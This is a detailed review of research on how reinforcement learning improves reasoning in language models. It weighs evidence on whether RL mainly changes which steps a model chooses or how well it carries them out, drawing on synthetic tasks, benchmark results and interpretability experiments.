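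To see why, suppose that 25 of 100 training examples are long and 75 are short. The long ones all start with the first input bit, since that is the running parity after one bit. About half of the short ones, or 37.5 on average, start with the same bit by coincidence and then stop. So after writing this bit, the network assigns a higher probability to stopping than to continuing. The two become equally likely when the fraction of long examples, p, is 1/3, which was also roughly the threshold in the experiments.

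Now add a round of RL. The network samples 100 answers, and a checker keeps the correct ones, which are the 25 long answers and about 37.5 lucky short ones. Long answers now make up 40% of what remains. After training on these, the network is above the threshold, so its most likely output is the full chain and the correct answer. In general, each round changes the fraction to

$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{2p}{1+p},$$

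which doubles the odds of a long answer. Even if only 1% of the examples are long, six rounds are enough.

Tsilivis and colleagues proved this for a simplified linear model trained with RL, using repeated rejection fine-tuning and a reward that checks every written step. The total training required stays polynomial in the number of bits unless long examples are exponentially rare. In the transformer experiments, GRPO also quickly raised accuracy from chance to 100%, even though it rewarded only the final answer.

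This is the clearest theoretical support for the selection-only claim so far. Pretraining teaches the network to carry out the steps, and RL makes it use them more often. However, the network has only one important choice to make, whether to stop or continue, and it has already learned the order of the steps from the long examples in pretraining. A model that has to combine func_15 and func_16 for the first time has had no such examples to learn from.

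In the experiments, RL failed when pretraining hadn't taught the steps. When networks were trained to multiply two 7-digit numbers, with worked solutions in 10% of the examples, they didn't learn the long format in any of three runs, and RL couldn't correct this. With 5-digit numbers and worked solutions in 25% of the examples, RL raised accuracy from about 0 to 100%.

Results with pretrained models fit the theory less closely. Tsilivis and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on grade-school mathematics problems, only 5% of which included the reasoning. With RL, it quickly matched the accuracy of a model fine-tuned on reasoning for every problem, as the theory predicts. It then kept improving, and its solutions no longer resembled the fine-tuning examples. The researchers think it was drawing on its pretraining, but the theory doesn't cover this phase.

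### When the reward checks only the final answer

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, proved a result about training without worked solutions. The prompt contains the arrows of two chains, such as 3 → 7 → 1 → 5 and 8 → 2 → 6 → 4, in scrambled order, along with a starting point such as 7. The network writes one number after another until it reaches the end of either chain. It gets a reward if it finishes at the end of the chain it started on, here 5, whatever it wrote on the way.

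The analysis assumes that after pretraining, the network is slightly more likely to follow an arrow forwards than backwards, and sometimes switches chains. If enough training problems start within a few steps of the end, RL makes every move go forwards with probability at least 1 − ε, even though wandering back and forth along the right chain would earn the same reward. The training time is at most proportional to n²/(cε²), where n is the length of the chains and c is the share of problems that start near the end. The network can then solve problems from any starting point, including ones further from the end than any in training.

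Without easy problems, the network hardly changes until it has trained for a time exponential in n. This is because a long jump to another part of either chain leaves it equally likely to finish at either end. If it avoids such jumps on 90% of moves, it makes two moves without a long jump in 81% of attempts, but fifty moves in only 0.5%. On long problems, almost every reward is therefore random and carries no information about the moves.

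This failure happens even though the network gets about half of the long problems right. This is why the definition of support in the first section requires a complete correct solution. A base model can score well on pass@k through lucky guesses and still give RL almost nothing to learn from.

The proof covers a one-layer linear transformer in which only the attention weights change, but Ran-Milo and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They trained it with RL on systems of arithmetic equations and tested it on problems of difficulty 15. Training only on problems of that difficulty gave 52.9% accuracy, while an even mix of difficulties 1 to 15 gave 96.2%. A mix of difficulties 1 to 10 gave 91.6%, even though it included no problems as hard as those in the test. Training only on very simple problems didn't work.

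It's harder to say whether RL improved selection or execution in the chain task, because the same change in three probabilities can be described either way. If moving forwards, moving backwards and jumping are separate primitives, RL changed only how often the network selected each one. But if the primitive is "follow the arrow", the network began with an unreliable version and RL made it reliable, which is a change in execution.

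## If a model already has the parts, does RL teach it to combine them?

A language model can often solve more problems before RL than after it, given enough attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, showed this by comparing pass@k at different values of k. With one sample per problem, the models after RL did better on mathematics benchmarks. With tens or hundreds of samples, the base models overtook them. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. Of the 25 hardest grade-school problems that the base model solved, 24 had at least one answer with correct reasoning, so lucky guesses don't explain the result on those problems. Yue and colleagues conclude that current RL makes a model more likely to write solutions it could already produce, and often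 narrows the range of problems it can solve.

This fits the selection-only claim well, but these benchmarks can't show whether RL taught a model to combine skills, because nobody knows exactly which skills a pretrained model has or how often it has seen them combined. Experiments with made-up skills come closer to showing this.

### Training on two functions and testing on more

Yuan and colleagues first taught Llama 3.1 8B Instruct their 25 string functions one at a time, using rejection fine-tuning on about 116,000 correct answers. They then split the functions into two groups, using one for the second stage of training and the other for the tests on combinations. A model could therefore do well on the tests only by learning something that carries over to functions it had never practised combining.

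The table shows percentage accuracy on the tests after three kinds of second-stage training.

| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | below 25 | near 0 |
| Rejection fine-tuning on two-function problems | 15 | at most 2.6 |
| RL on two-function problems | 64 | 27 |

RL on two-function problems, along with a run that mixed single functions and pairs, also raised accuracy on longer problems, from about 5% to around 30% with three functions and from 1% to 15% with four. The reward depended only on the final string, and the model saw no worked examples of combining functions.

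In one test problem, the model had to interlace 'vptqj' with 'nar', which gives 'vnpatrqj', and then append 'xbh' with its vowels removed. Since 'xbh' has no vowels, the correct answer is 'vnpatrqjxbh'. Before the second stage, the model interlaced the two strings, with two letters in the wrong order, and never got to 'xbh'. After RL on single functions, it looked at both functions but left 'xbh' out of its answer. After RL on pairs, it got the problem right.

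Yuan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to sort answers to three-function problems by type of mistake. In the three models without RL on pairs, more than half the failures came from ignoring the composition altogether, and more than 35% from misunderstanding how the functions fit together. After RL on pairs, the model never ignored the composition. Its most common failure, at 55%, was a mistake inside a single function.

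Ignoring a function is a selection error, since the model stops one cycle too early. The first stage of training may have taught it to do this, because all 116,000 answers ended after one function. So this experiment supports the idea that RL mostly improves selection, but it doesn't show that execution stayed the same. The count includes mistakes inside a function only when the model has understood the composition, so it leaves out any such mistakes the model made before RL.

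It's surprising that rejection fine-tuning did so badly on the same problems, because in the parity task of Tsilivis and colleagues, repeatedly training on correct answers was enough to make the right procedure dominate. Yuan and colleagues' model may have learned to combine the functions it trained on without learning a habit that carries over to other functions. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* found a similar contrast on data-structure problems, where supervised training on worked solutions did well on short problems but much worse than RL on longer ones. However, the two string runs also differed in learning rate, which was 20 times as high for rejection fine-tuning.

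### Does the skill of combining transfer?

Yuan and colleagues also tested whether RL on strings helps with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 95, 14 and 18 and a target of 99, one answer is 95 + 18 − 14. A model that had learned the basic skills of both tasks solved about 17% of three-number problems. After RL on single string functions it solved about 20%, and after RL that included pairs of string functions it solved 35%. On four-number problems, the model trained with pairs solved about 6%, while the others were close to zero. A model that had the same RL but had never learned the basic Countdown skills failed completely.

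This means RL changed something more general than the choice between particular string functions. The model may have learned a general way of combining skills, or a simpler habit such as continuing until the answer uses every part of the problem. We can't tell which from the results, but either could improve selection on a task that wasn't used in RL training.

The string experiment also partly answers Yue and colleagues. On problems with one or two functions, where the model already had a high pass@k, extra samples narrowed the gap between the models before and after RL, as Yue and colleagues found. On five-function problems, the gap grew from 4 percentage points with one sample to about 25 with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the mathematics benchmarks mostly contain problems that base models can already solve, so a model has little need to learn anything new from RL.

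But better choices at each step could fully explain a growing gap without a new mechanism, because their effects multiply over a five-step problem.

### Choosing between whole strategies

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) looked at a larger choice, between two ways of solving a problem. They used arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after dividing by 11, and replaced the numbers with arbitrary symbols so that the model couldn't rely on arithmetic it already knew.

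In an evaluation problem, the model starts from a known number and applies a list of operations. With arithmetic modulo 11, starting from 7 and then adding 3, adding 10 and multiplying by 4 gives 10, 9 and 3. In an inversion problem, the model is given the result and has to find the starting number. If adding 3 and then 1 gives 3, again modulo 11, the starting number was 10.

The model can work forwards or backwards on either type of problem. Working forwards is easy for evaluation, but for inversion the model has to carry an unknown x through every operation and solve an equation at the end. Working backwards is easy for inversion, because the model undoes one operation at a time, but awkward for evaluation.

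The researchers trained three versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on worked solutions with two to five operations. They trained one version only on forward solutions, one only on backward solutions, and one on a random mix of the two, regardless of problem type. They then ran RL on problems with six to nine operations. The table shows percentage accuracy on these longer problems before and after RL.

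| Worked solutions | Evaluation problems | Inversion problems |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 97.1 → 99.3 | 10.7 → 11.0 |
| Backward only | 11.9 → 11.6 | 38.9 → 96.0 |
| Both | 64.3 → 97.1 | 27.1 → 94.1 |

The model that knew both strategies took about 40 training steps to learn to work forwards on evaluation problems and backwards on inversion problems. When 75% or 90% of the RL problems were evaluation problems, the share of forward solutions rose to match. The models that knew only one strategy never discovered the other and stayed near 11% on the type of problem that didn't suit their strategy.

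Krishnamurthy and colleagues attribute most of the mixed model's gain to this routing, which selects among whole strategies. The table allows a rough check. If the mixed model had learned perfect routing but used each strategy only as well as the single-strategy models did before RL, it would score about 97% on evaluation and 39% on inversion, or 68% on average. It actually went from 47% to 96%, so by this estimate routing accounts for 21 of the 49 points and better use of the strategies for the other 28.

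The division of credit changes if we count the better use of each strategy first. A model that used each strategy as well as the single-strategy models did after RL, but still picked one at random, would score only about 55%. Adding routing would then be worth 41 points. The effects of routing and skill multiply, so there's no single correct way to divide the credit, but both clearly matter a great deal.

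The same study also tests composition, and the result seems to contradict Yuan and colleagues. Each problem chained several evaluation and inversion problems, with the answer to one feeding into the next. The model was trained with RL on chains of three to five parts. RL greatly improved accuracy on these chains if the worked solutions had included some two-part chains. If the solutions had included only separate problems, RL gave no improvement at all, even though the model had practised both types of problem. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that RL can extend an existing skill of composing but doesn't create one.

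### How often does RL see a correct solution?

GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong. If a model writes a correct solution with probability 0.0001, the probability that a group of eight contains at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^8 \approx 0.0008,$$

or about one group in 1,250. A run of 500 updates with 32 groups each would include only about 13 groups with a success.

This rate falls sharply as the number of parts grows. If a model gets each part right 10% of the time, about one group in 13 contains a success on two-part problems, but only one in 1,250 on four-part problems.

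A rare success does have a strong effect. One correct answer in a group of eight gets an advantage of about +2.65, compared with +1.73 for each when two are correct. If the update also makes correct solutions to other problems more likely, the next success comes sooner. A run can therefore score zero for a long time and then improve quickly, or it can end before it starts to improve.

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) tested this on three small models with two operations on five-digit strings. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Applying F to 48213 gives 82134, and applying G to that gives 12134. Each test problem used two to four operations and included both F and G. A model got a reward only if every intermediate string was correct, so it couldn't earn one by guessing the final answer.

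After training on F and G separately, all three models carried out each operation almost perfectly. But when Qu sampled 64 answers to each of 150 composition problems, none of the models produced a correct solution.

RL then failed completely for Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, but it raised Gemma-3-1B to 47.6%. Qu found in Gemma's training logs that, before RL, the model had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. If it solved each of those 6 exactly once, about 1 in 21,000 attempts succeeded, and about 1 in 2,700 groups of eight would contain a success. Gemma's learning may therefore have started from a few correct answers. This explanation came after the result, and Qu reports no matching count for the two Qwen models.

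Qu also varied the training before RL. The table shows the percentage of single attempts that were correct before and after RL. The figure after RL is an average over three runs.

| Training before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 100 compositions | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 compositions | 0.3 → 17.2 | 0.1 → 23.4 | 0.5 → 39.9 |
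| F and G separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 compositions | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| F and G, then 300 compositions | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

RL made substantial progress even when the initial success rate was only a few tenths of a per cent. It also increased the share of problems that the models could solve within 64 attempts, from 7.3% to 32.2% for Qwen2.5-1.5B with F, G and 100 compositions. When that share was already high before RL, as for Qwen3-1.7B with 300 compositions, most of the gain was in the success rate on a single attempt. Qu argues that Yue and colleagues' results come from this situation, where the model already has both the skills and some complete solutions.

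The models in the third row learned F alone and saw G only inside compositions. They sometimes solved whole compositions that needed G, and RL made them much better at this. Oddly, before RL they almost always failed when asked to carry out G alone. By the usual test of a primitive, they didn't have G, even though their weights could clearly perform it in the right context.

Testing skills separately can therefore underestimate, as well as overestimate, what a model can do in context. If RL makes a model better at a skill tested alone, part of that gain may come from learning to recognise an unfamiliar kind of question.

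### Can support explain the conflicting results?

Yuan and colleagues ran RL on problems with two functions, and their model could already solve many of them given enough attempts. Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran RL on chains of three to five parts, and without composition examples, their model may almost never have written a complete solution. Whether RL teaches a model to compose could then depend on support, meaning how often the model writes a complete correct solution before RL.

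A shortage of rewards can't be the whole explanation, though. Every answer in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' task is one of 11 symbols, so a random guess is right about 9% of the time, and the scores of around 11% on unsuitable problems look a lot like guessing. If the model always answered with one of the symbols, more than half of all groups of eight would contain a correct guess.

Much like the random rewards on long chains in Ran-Milo and colleagues' analysis, those rewards would carry almost no information about how to chain the parts, so support could still be close to zero.

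Several parts of this explanation remain untested. Krishnamurthy and colleagues don't report how often their model solved composition problems before RL, so low support there is only a plausible guess. Their experiment also differed from Yuan and colleagues' in using a model with 1.5 billion parameters instead of 8 billion, about 1,000 RL problems instead of 50,000, and groups of 8 instead of 16. Running RL on two-part chains without any composition examples would help test the explanation. If the model wrote some complete solutions and still didn't improve, low support couldn't be the reason.

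The composition examples in Qu's experiment both increase support and teach the model how to compose, so the experiment doesn't show which effect made RL work. A cleaner test would keep the model the same and sample many more answers per problem. If support is what matters, the Qwen models that failed should start learning once each group of answers is large enough to include a correct one, provided the models can write a correct solution at all.

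Support also doesn't explain why RL succeeded and rejection fine-tuning failed in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, since both methods started from the same model and problems.

### Does execution improve as well?

The selection-only claim holds only if execution stays the same. Yuan and colleagues report that RL on single functions brought accuracy on them to about 90%, but they don't give accuracy on single functions after RL on pairs in their text. The 64% accuracy on two-function problems suggests that the model got each function right at least 80% of the time, if the two were equally hard and their errors independent. That is compatible with either no change in execution or a modest improvement.

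Execution may also be harder inside a composition. The single-function training used strings of 3 to 10 characters, but some functions double every character or repeat the whole string, so the next function can receive a much longer input than any in that training. A model could be reliable at each function alone and still need to improve its execution to combine them.

*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 24 of the same string functions and measured single-function accuracy directly. Its supervised training and RL both used only three-function problems. RL raised accuracy on single functions by 43.7 percentage points over supervised training alone, and on new combinations by about 40 points on average.

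Qu's result is a reason to be cautious about reading that as a large change in execution. A model that has only seen three-function problems might fail on a single function because it tries to apply too many, which would be a selection error. The average gain probably includes improvements in both execution and selection.

Kong and colleagues ran a second experiment that is easier to interpret. They took a model that had supervised training on three-function problems, ran 300 steps of RL on either single functions or three-function problems, and tested the resulting models on new four-function problems. Accuracy was 4.8% before RL, 14.8% after RL on single functions, and 42.6% after RL on three-function problems. If the four steps in each problem were equally hard and their errors independent, these figures would correspond to success rates of about 47%, 62% and 81% per step.

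RL on single functions can't teach a model much about how to order them, so the rise from 47% to 62% probably comes mostly from better execution. Single-function RL helped here but not in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because supervised training had already shown this model how to compose functions. The further rise to 81% could come from selection or from better execution on the kinds of input that occur inside a composition.

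Kong and colleagues then left 8 of the 24 functions out of RL. Accuracy was lower on compositions that used those functions. Practising the functions alone during RL didn't help much with deeper compositions, but practising compositions that contained them did. If RL taught only a general rule such as "apply the innermost function first", which functions the problems contained should matter less. Some of what RL improves therefore seems to be specific to using particular functions within compositions. This qualifies Yuan and colleagues' finding that composition transfers to unpractised functions, since that transfer can be incomplete.

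The conference abstract for *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* emphasises the exploration that RL provides, but the full paper gives supervised training an equal role because that training supplies examples that already combine the functions. After RL, accuracy on new three-function problems was 36% when supervised training had left out four functions and 55% when it had covered them all. Results were best when supervised training covered every function and RL used combinations that the supervised examples didn't contain.

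### Why single steps transfer poorly

The same pattern appears outside string functions. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* compares RL on single operations with RL on sequences of operations, using arrays, search trees and other data structures. In one array task, the model starts with [1, 2, 3], inserts 4 at position 2, deletes the item at position 0, and inserts 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

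RL on single operations improved accuracy on those operations but helped little with sequences. RL on sequences greatly improved accuracy on sequences and mostly kept or improved accuracy on single operations. The difference between the two kinds of training was larger when the sequence mixed different operations, and larger still when the model had to work on separate branches and then merge the results. A small test on requests that need several software tools showed the same pattern.

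The paper explains this with a bound on the probability of failing a sequence:

$$P(\text{failure}) \leq C \times \varepsilon$$

Here ε is the error rate on single operations, and C measures how much more often the model encounters some situation in sequences than in single-operation training. For a sequence of T steps that the model has some chance of completing, C is at least T. With ten steps and an error rate of 1%, the best possible guarantee is therefore a failure rate of at most 10%.

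C can be much larger. Suppose half of all ten-step problems contain a certain situation once, such as deleting an item just after inserting another, but only 0.5% of the single-operation training examples resemble it. Then C is at least 100, and the guarantee is useless because the model could fail every time in that situation and still be more than 99% accurate on single operations.

If a mistake in the first step ruins the final answer, a model can't do well on sequences unless it also does first steps well. Rewarding the whole sequence therefore rewards execution as well as selection, even when nobody trains the single skills directly. This is another reason to doubt that RL on compositions changes only selection.

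Krishnamurthy and colleagues' backward-only model had only one strategy, so RL couldn't help by routing problems between strategies. RL still raised its accuracy on inversion problems with six to nine operations from 38.9% to 96.0%. If errors are independent and problems average 7.5 operations, accuracy per operation rose from about 88% to 99.5%. Some of the gain could come from keeping track of which operation to undo next, but the problem lists the operations in order, so better execution is the more likely explanation. The gain appeared only when RL used these longer problems. RL on problems with two to five operations lowered inversion accuracy to 25.6%.

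### Planning and execution in mathematics

In *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, Qin, Park and colleagues (2025) tried to separate planning from execution in ordinary mathematics. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, then sampled 64 answers to each of 500 school-level problems. GPT-4.1-mini checked whether an answer contained all the essential steps of a reference solution and, if so, whether it carried them out correctly.

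Even the smallest model had a valid plan for most problems, and larger models differed mainly in how well they carried out their plans. GRPO improved execution at every size and affected planning less. This is nearly the opposite of the selection-only claim.

The 1.5B model's gains were largest on problems it already solved some of the time. On training problems it had solved in 40% of attempts, GRPO raised accuracy by 45 percentage points. On test problems, the largest gain was about 35 points, for those it had solved in around 60% of attempts. After RL, it still didn't solve any test problem it had failed in all 64 attempts before RL, which is consistent with Yue and colleagues' results.

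Qin and colleagues also built an artificial task in which the model has to work out a hidden sequence of actions from the question and then apply it. In the original version, RL barely increased the number of problems the model could solve within 128 attempts. The increase was larger when they removed misleading cues or reduced the number of possible actions, and much larger when they used four times as many problems for RL. So the limit in their mathematics experiment may not apply to RL in general.

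Part of the improvement in execution came from making the model less sensitive to chance. Before GRPO, raising the temperature, which makes the choice of each token more random, made the 1.5B model much less accurate on easy problems. After GRPO, it made little difference. On one problem, whether the model reached the right answer depended heavily on whether it had written "unit" or "block", although either word would have worked. A model may be able to carry out a step and still get it wrong because of an unimportant earlier word. Making such errors less likely improves execution without adding a new skill.

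These categories don't match selection and execution exactly. The plans had only three or four broad steps, so using the wrong number partway through a correct plan counted as an execution error, whereas fetching the wrong input in the string task counts as a selection error. But GRPO also reduced elementary mistakes, such as claiming that a triangle has six sides, which are hard to describe as choosing the wrong skill. It did little for mistakes about high-school-level facts. Which factor RL improves most may therefore depend on where the model was initially weak. Yuan and colleagues' model could apply its functions but usually stopped too early, while Qin and colleagues' models usually had the right plan but made mistakes carrying it out.

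## What does RL change inside the network?

Better selection and better execution both raised accuracy in the training experiments of the previous section, so accuracy alone can't distinguish them. Researchers who have the weights can better distinguish them by combining the RL-trained model's choices with the base model's execution. If RL changes only selection, this hybrid should match the RL-trained model's accuracy.

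Venhoff and colleagues built something close to this, and their results are the strongest internal evidence that RL mostly changes selection.

### Finding and triggering types of reasoning step

They first needed a list of the types of step that reasoning models write. They took about 430,000 sentences of reasoning and averaged the model's internal states over each sentence, which gives one long list of numbers, x, per sentence. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that has to rebuild x from a limited set of directions:

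$$\hat{x} = b + z_1 w_1 + z_2 w_2 + \dots + z_n w_n$$

The directions wᵢ and the offset b are the same for every sentence, and the weights zᵢ show how much of each direction a sentence contains. At most three of the zᵢ can be non-zero for any sentence, so each direction has to capture something that many sentences share. Sparse autoencoders for language models usually have a very large number of directions, but these had only 5 to 15 because the aim was to find broad types of step.

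A language model then named each direction after reading the sentences where that direction was strongest. For an RL-trained model with 7 billion parameters, the names include "Performing Calculation Steps", "Listing Given Data" and "Stepwise Analysis". A person labelled the same 15 groups without seeing these names, and their labels fully matched the model's for eight groups and partly matched for six. Retraining the autoencoder from different random starting points gave almost the same directions, so the categories are fairly stable.

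To trigger each type of step in the base model, the researchers used steering vectors. A steering vector is a list of numbers that is added to a model's internal state as it runs, to push its output in some direction. If h is the base model's internal state and v_c is the vector for category c, steering replaces h with

$$h + \alpha(h, c)\, v_c,$$

where a small extra network calculates the strength α. The researchers ran the base model over text by the RL-trained model and found the places where the base model's most likely next token was a different one. They then adjusted the vectors and strengths to make the RL-trained model's token more likely there. The base model's own weights stayed fixed.

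### The hybrid

To generate an answer, the hybrid runs both models on the same text. If their most likely next tokens match, it adds that token to the answer. If not, the autoencoder assigns the RL-trained model's internal state to a category, and the base model generates the next token with that category's vector added.

In one example, the task is to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| when ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for all x from 0 to 1. The base model got this wrong. The hybrid first arrived at 1, wrote that this seemed too low, and tried a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1, which gives the correct answer, 17. Steering affected about 12% of the hybrid's tokens.

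Venhoff and colleagues tested nine pairs of base and trained models. Four of the trained models are from the Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) family, trained with RL directly from Qwen2.5 base models. Four are distilled, meaning that they learned by supervised fine-tuning on answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek R1. QwQ-32B had both kinds of training. The table shows what percentage of the accuracy gap the hybrid closed between each base model and its trained counterpart. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, MATH500 contains harder competition-style problems, and the third set has 1,000 more problems from the same source as MATH500.

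| Trained model | GSM8K | MATH500 | 1,000 more | Tokens steered on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ 0.5B (RL) | 83.0 | 95.3 | 107.4 | 5.9 |
| ORZ 1.5B (RL) | 71.3 | 82.7 | 88.3 | 4.9 |
| ORZ 7B (RL) | 87.8 | 49.7 | 49.1 | 5.9 |
| ORZ 32B (RL) | 93.6 | 59.8 | 49.2 | 12.2 |
| R1 distilled 1.5B | −3.0 | 5.7 | −8.5 | 12.0 |
| R1 distilled 8B | −3.4 | 1.2 | −5.5 | 12.5 |
| R1 distilled 14B | 22.2 | 18.3 | 15.4 | 12.9 |
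| R1 distilled 32B | 31.8 | 14.8 | 12.5 | 23.4 |
| QwQ-32B (both) | 29.1 | 14.3 | 16.3 | 22.7 |

The RL pairs average about 76%. The reported figure for distillation is 11%, which matches the average of the last five rows. Without QwQ-32B, that average would be about 8%. Venhoff and colleagues say the difference supports their view that RL mainly teaches timing, and conclude that distillation changes the types of step.

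They also randomized parts of the method one at a time, using the 1.5B and 32B RL pairs. With these pairs, the full hybrid closed about 77% of the gap on GSM8K and MATH500. Choosing the category at random reduced this to between 20 and 28%. Replacing the trained vectors with random ones of the same length made the hybrid worse than the base model alone. Steering at random positions also made the 1.5B hybrid worse than its base model, but the 32B hybrid still closed 28% of the gap. The benefit therefore depends on the directions and categories, and at least partly on the timing.

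### How much does the RL-trained model give away?

The average was 76%, but results differed greatly between easy and hard problems. On MATH500, the 32B base model scored 61.1%, the hybrid 81.8%, and the RL-trained model 95.8%. On both harder sets, the 7B and 32B hybrids closed only about 50 to 60% of the gap. The rest of the gap could come from better execution or from choices too fine for 15 categories to express.

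A bigger problem is that the RL-trained model runs throughout and influences every token. The base model writes a token without steering only when it is also the RL-trained model's first choice, which is true of between 88 and 95% of the tokens in the RL pairs' answers on MATH500. Suppose the base model is about to write 404 + 405 = 819, while the RL-trained model would write 809. The models disagree at the second digit, and a vector for calculation steps might be enough to push the base model to its second choice, 0. The hybrid would then have corrected an execution error, even though the RL-trained model supplied only a position and a category.

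Venhoff and colleagues argue that the interventions are too sparse to produce correct answers by manipulating individual tokens. But in a 500-token answer with 60 steered tokens and 15 categories, the positions and categories together could carry up to about 500 bits, while a three-digit answer takes only 10. The failure with random vectors does show that knowing where the models disagree isn't enough if the vectors push in a meaningless direction. A more direct control would take the base model's second choice at each disagreement, without any vectors, but none of their ablations does this.

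The comparison with distillation is a better defence. ORZ 32B and the distilled 32B model both started from Qwen2.5-32B. The distilled model was just as accurate and triggered steering almost twice as often, yet its hybrid closed much less of the gap. If a strong model's disagreements were enough to reveal the solution, that hybrid should have done well too. But distilled models also write in a very different style. For the distilled 14B model on MATH500, 82% of the steering was for restating the problem, so many of its disagreements may have had little to do with finding the solution. Venhoff and colleagues note that low recovery could reflect a limit of their vectors instead of a real change in the model's mechanisms.

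The categories are also too broad to match selection and execution closely. A vector for "apply a function" wouldn't specify whether the base model should apply func_15 or func_16. In the RL pairs, the categories that fired most often were for calculating, planning and stating answers. For ORZ 32B on MATH500, "Performing Calculations" alone made up 37% of the steering. Helping a model while it calculates could easily improve execution.

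The prompts also differed, since the base model and the hybrid received only the question, while the RL-trained model was also told to reason step by step. Venhoff and colleagues kept the base prompt minimal so that any reasoning would have to come from the vectors. But a better prompt might have closed some of the gap, and the vectors may work partly by making the base model work more carefully.

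Independent checks are limited so far. Nasvytis (2025), in *Reproducibility Report*, tried to reproduce an earlier version with one small distilled pair and got much lower accuracy for the hybrid, possibly because of different answer grading. The original also found no recovery for that pair, so the attempt provides little evidence about the RL result.

### Swapping individual tokens

A simpler experiment copies tokens from the RL-trained model instead of using vectors. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, did this with Qwen3-4B-Base and a version they trained with GRPO. They gave both models the same prompt on 120 problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. They sampled from the base model except where the two models' most likely next tokens differed, and there they used the RL-trained model's token.

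| What the base model received | Accuracy (%) | Share of RL's gain (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0 | 0 |
| "Alright" as its first word | 13.2 | 35 |
| "Alright", then its own most likely token at each disagreement | 14.7 | 51 |
| The RL-trained model's token at each disagreement | 18.4 | 90.5 |
| RL-trained model alone | 19.3 | 100 |

The models disagreed at only about 4% of positions. One opening word seems to account for about a third of the gain, although the exact share is uncertain. Starting with "Alright, I" gave only 11.6%, and the base model's score varied by about two percentage points between runs. Most of the gain came from later tokens.

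These results follow largely from the test's design. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) ran a similar test in which the base model always wrote its most likely token, and replacing 1 to 4% of its tokens with the RL-trained model's matched that model's accuracy exactly. But if every token is either one the two models agree on or one from the RL-trained model, the result is the text the RL-trained model would have written on its own, so the accuracy has to match. Zhang and colleagues' test is nearly circular, but not completely, because they sampled from the base model where the models agreed.

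The experiments show that the two models' first choices rarely differ. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) likewise found that only a small fraction of token probabilities change substantially after RL. Zhang and colleagues also found that using the base model's less certain sampling at the other 96% of positions lowers performance very little. If RL had helped mainly by making the base model more certain of tokens it already preferred, this mixture of the two models should have done much worse.

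That is good evidence against a broad improvement in execution, but it doesn't rule out a narrow one. Replacing 4% of a 6,000-token answer changes about 240 tokens, which is more than enough to include every arithmetic slip. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 correct answers to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts, and found that about 75% of the replacements were ordinary words, many of them paraphrases. Numbers made up 2.2%, or about five per answer, and a single wrong number can make a solution wrong.

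Other replacements look like selection. In one answer, just after the sum 404 + 405 = 809, the RL-trained model supplied "Wait", and the base model went on to check whether it had counted anything twice.

The swaps also complicate the idea that RL teaches a model *when* to use what it knows. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, choosing the positions by the base model's uncertainty worked about as well as using the actual disagreements, as long as the tokens came from the RL-trained model. Zhang and colleagues also found that the base model's confidence helps predict where RL changes the probabilities most. So the base model already has some of the information about where the important choices are, but it doesn't make the right choice there. This still counts as selection, but the roles differ from those in the hybrid, where the RL-trained model supplied the timing and the type of step,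 and the base model supplied the token.

Could the base model find the right choices by simply favouring answers it already considers likely? Zhang and colleagues tested this with power sampling, which draws whole answers in proportion to a power of their probability, here the fourth:

$$P_{\text{new}}(\text{answer}) \propto P_{\text{base}}(\text{answer})^4$$

Exaggerating the base model's preferences, so that an answer twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely, recovered only 18 to 27% of RL's gain on MATH500 for three pairs of models. On AIME, it gave no consistent improvement. So RL does more than exaggerate existing preferences. The reward makes some choices more likely because they lead to correct answers, including choices that were unlikely under the base model.

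The token swaps are also relevant to Yue and colleagues' finding that base models catch up with RL-trained models when both get many attempts. With 256 attempts per AIME problem, Zhang and colleagues' base model solved 61.6% of the problems, the RL-trained model 61.4%, and the mixture 67.5%. The mixture's lead over the RL-trained model probably isn't due to chance, though its lead over the base model could be. The choices RL teaches can therefore help with problems that the RL-trained model rarely solves, perhaps because the base model tries a wider range of approaches.

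### Attention heads that appear during training

Comparing outputs can't show which parts of the network changed. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, looked for changes in attention heads. They ran the base model and the trained model on two versions of an input, one with the model's own usual style of answer and one with the other model's. For each connection between components, they multiplied the difference in signal between the two versions by how sensitive the output was to that signal. They kept the connections with the highest scores as the model's circuit. A head counts as emergent if it is in the trained model's circuit but not in the base model's.

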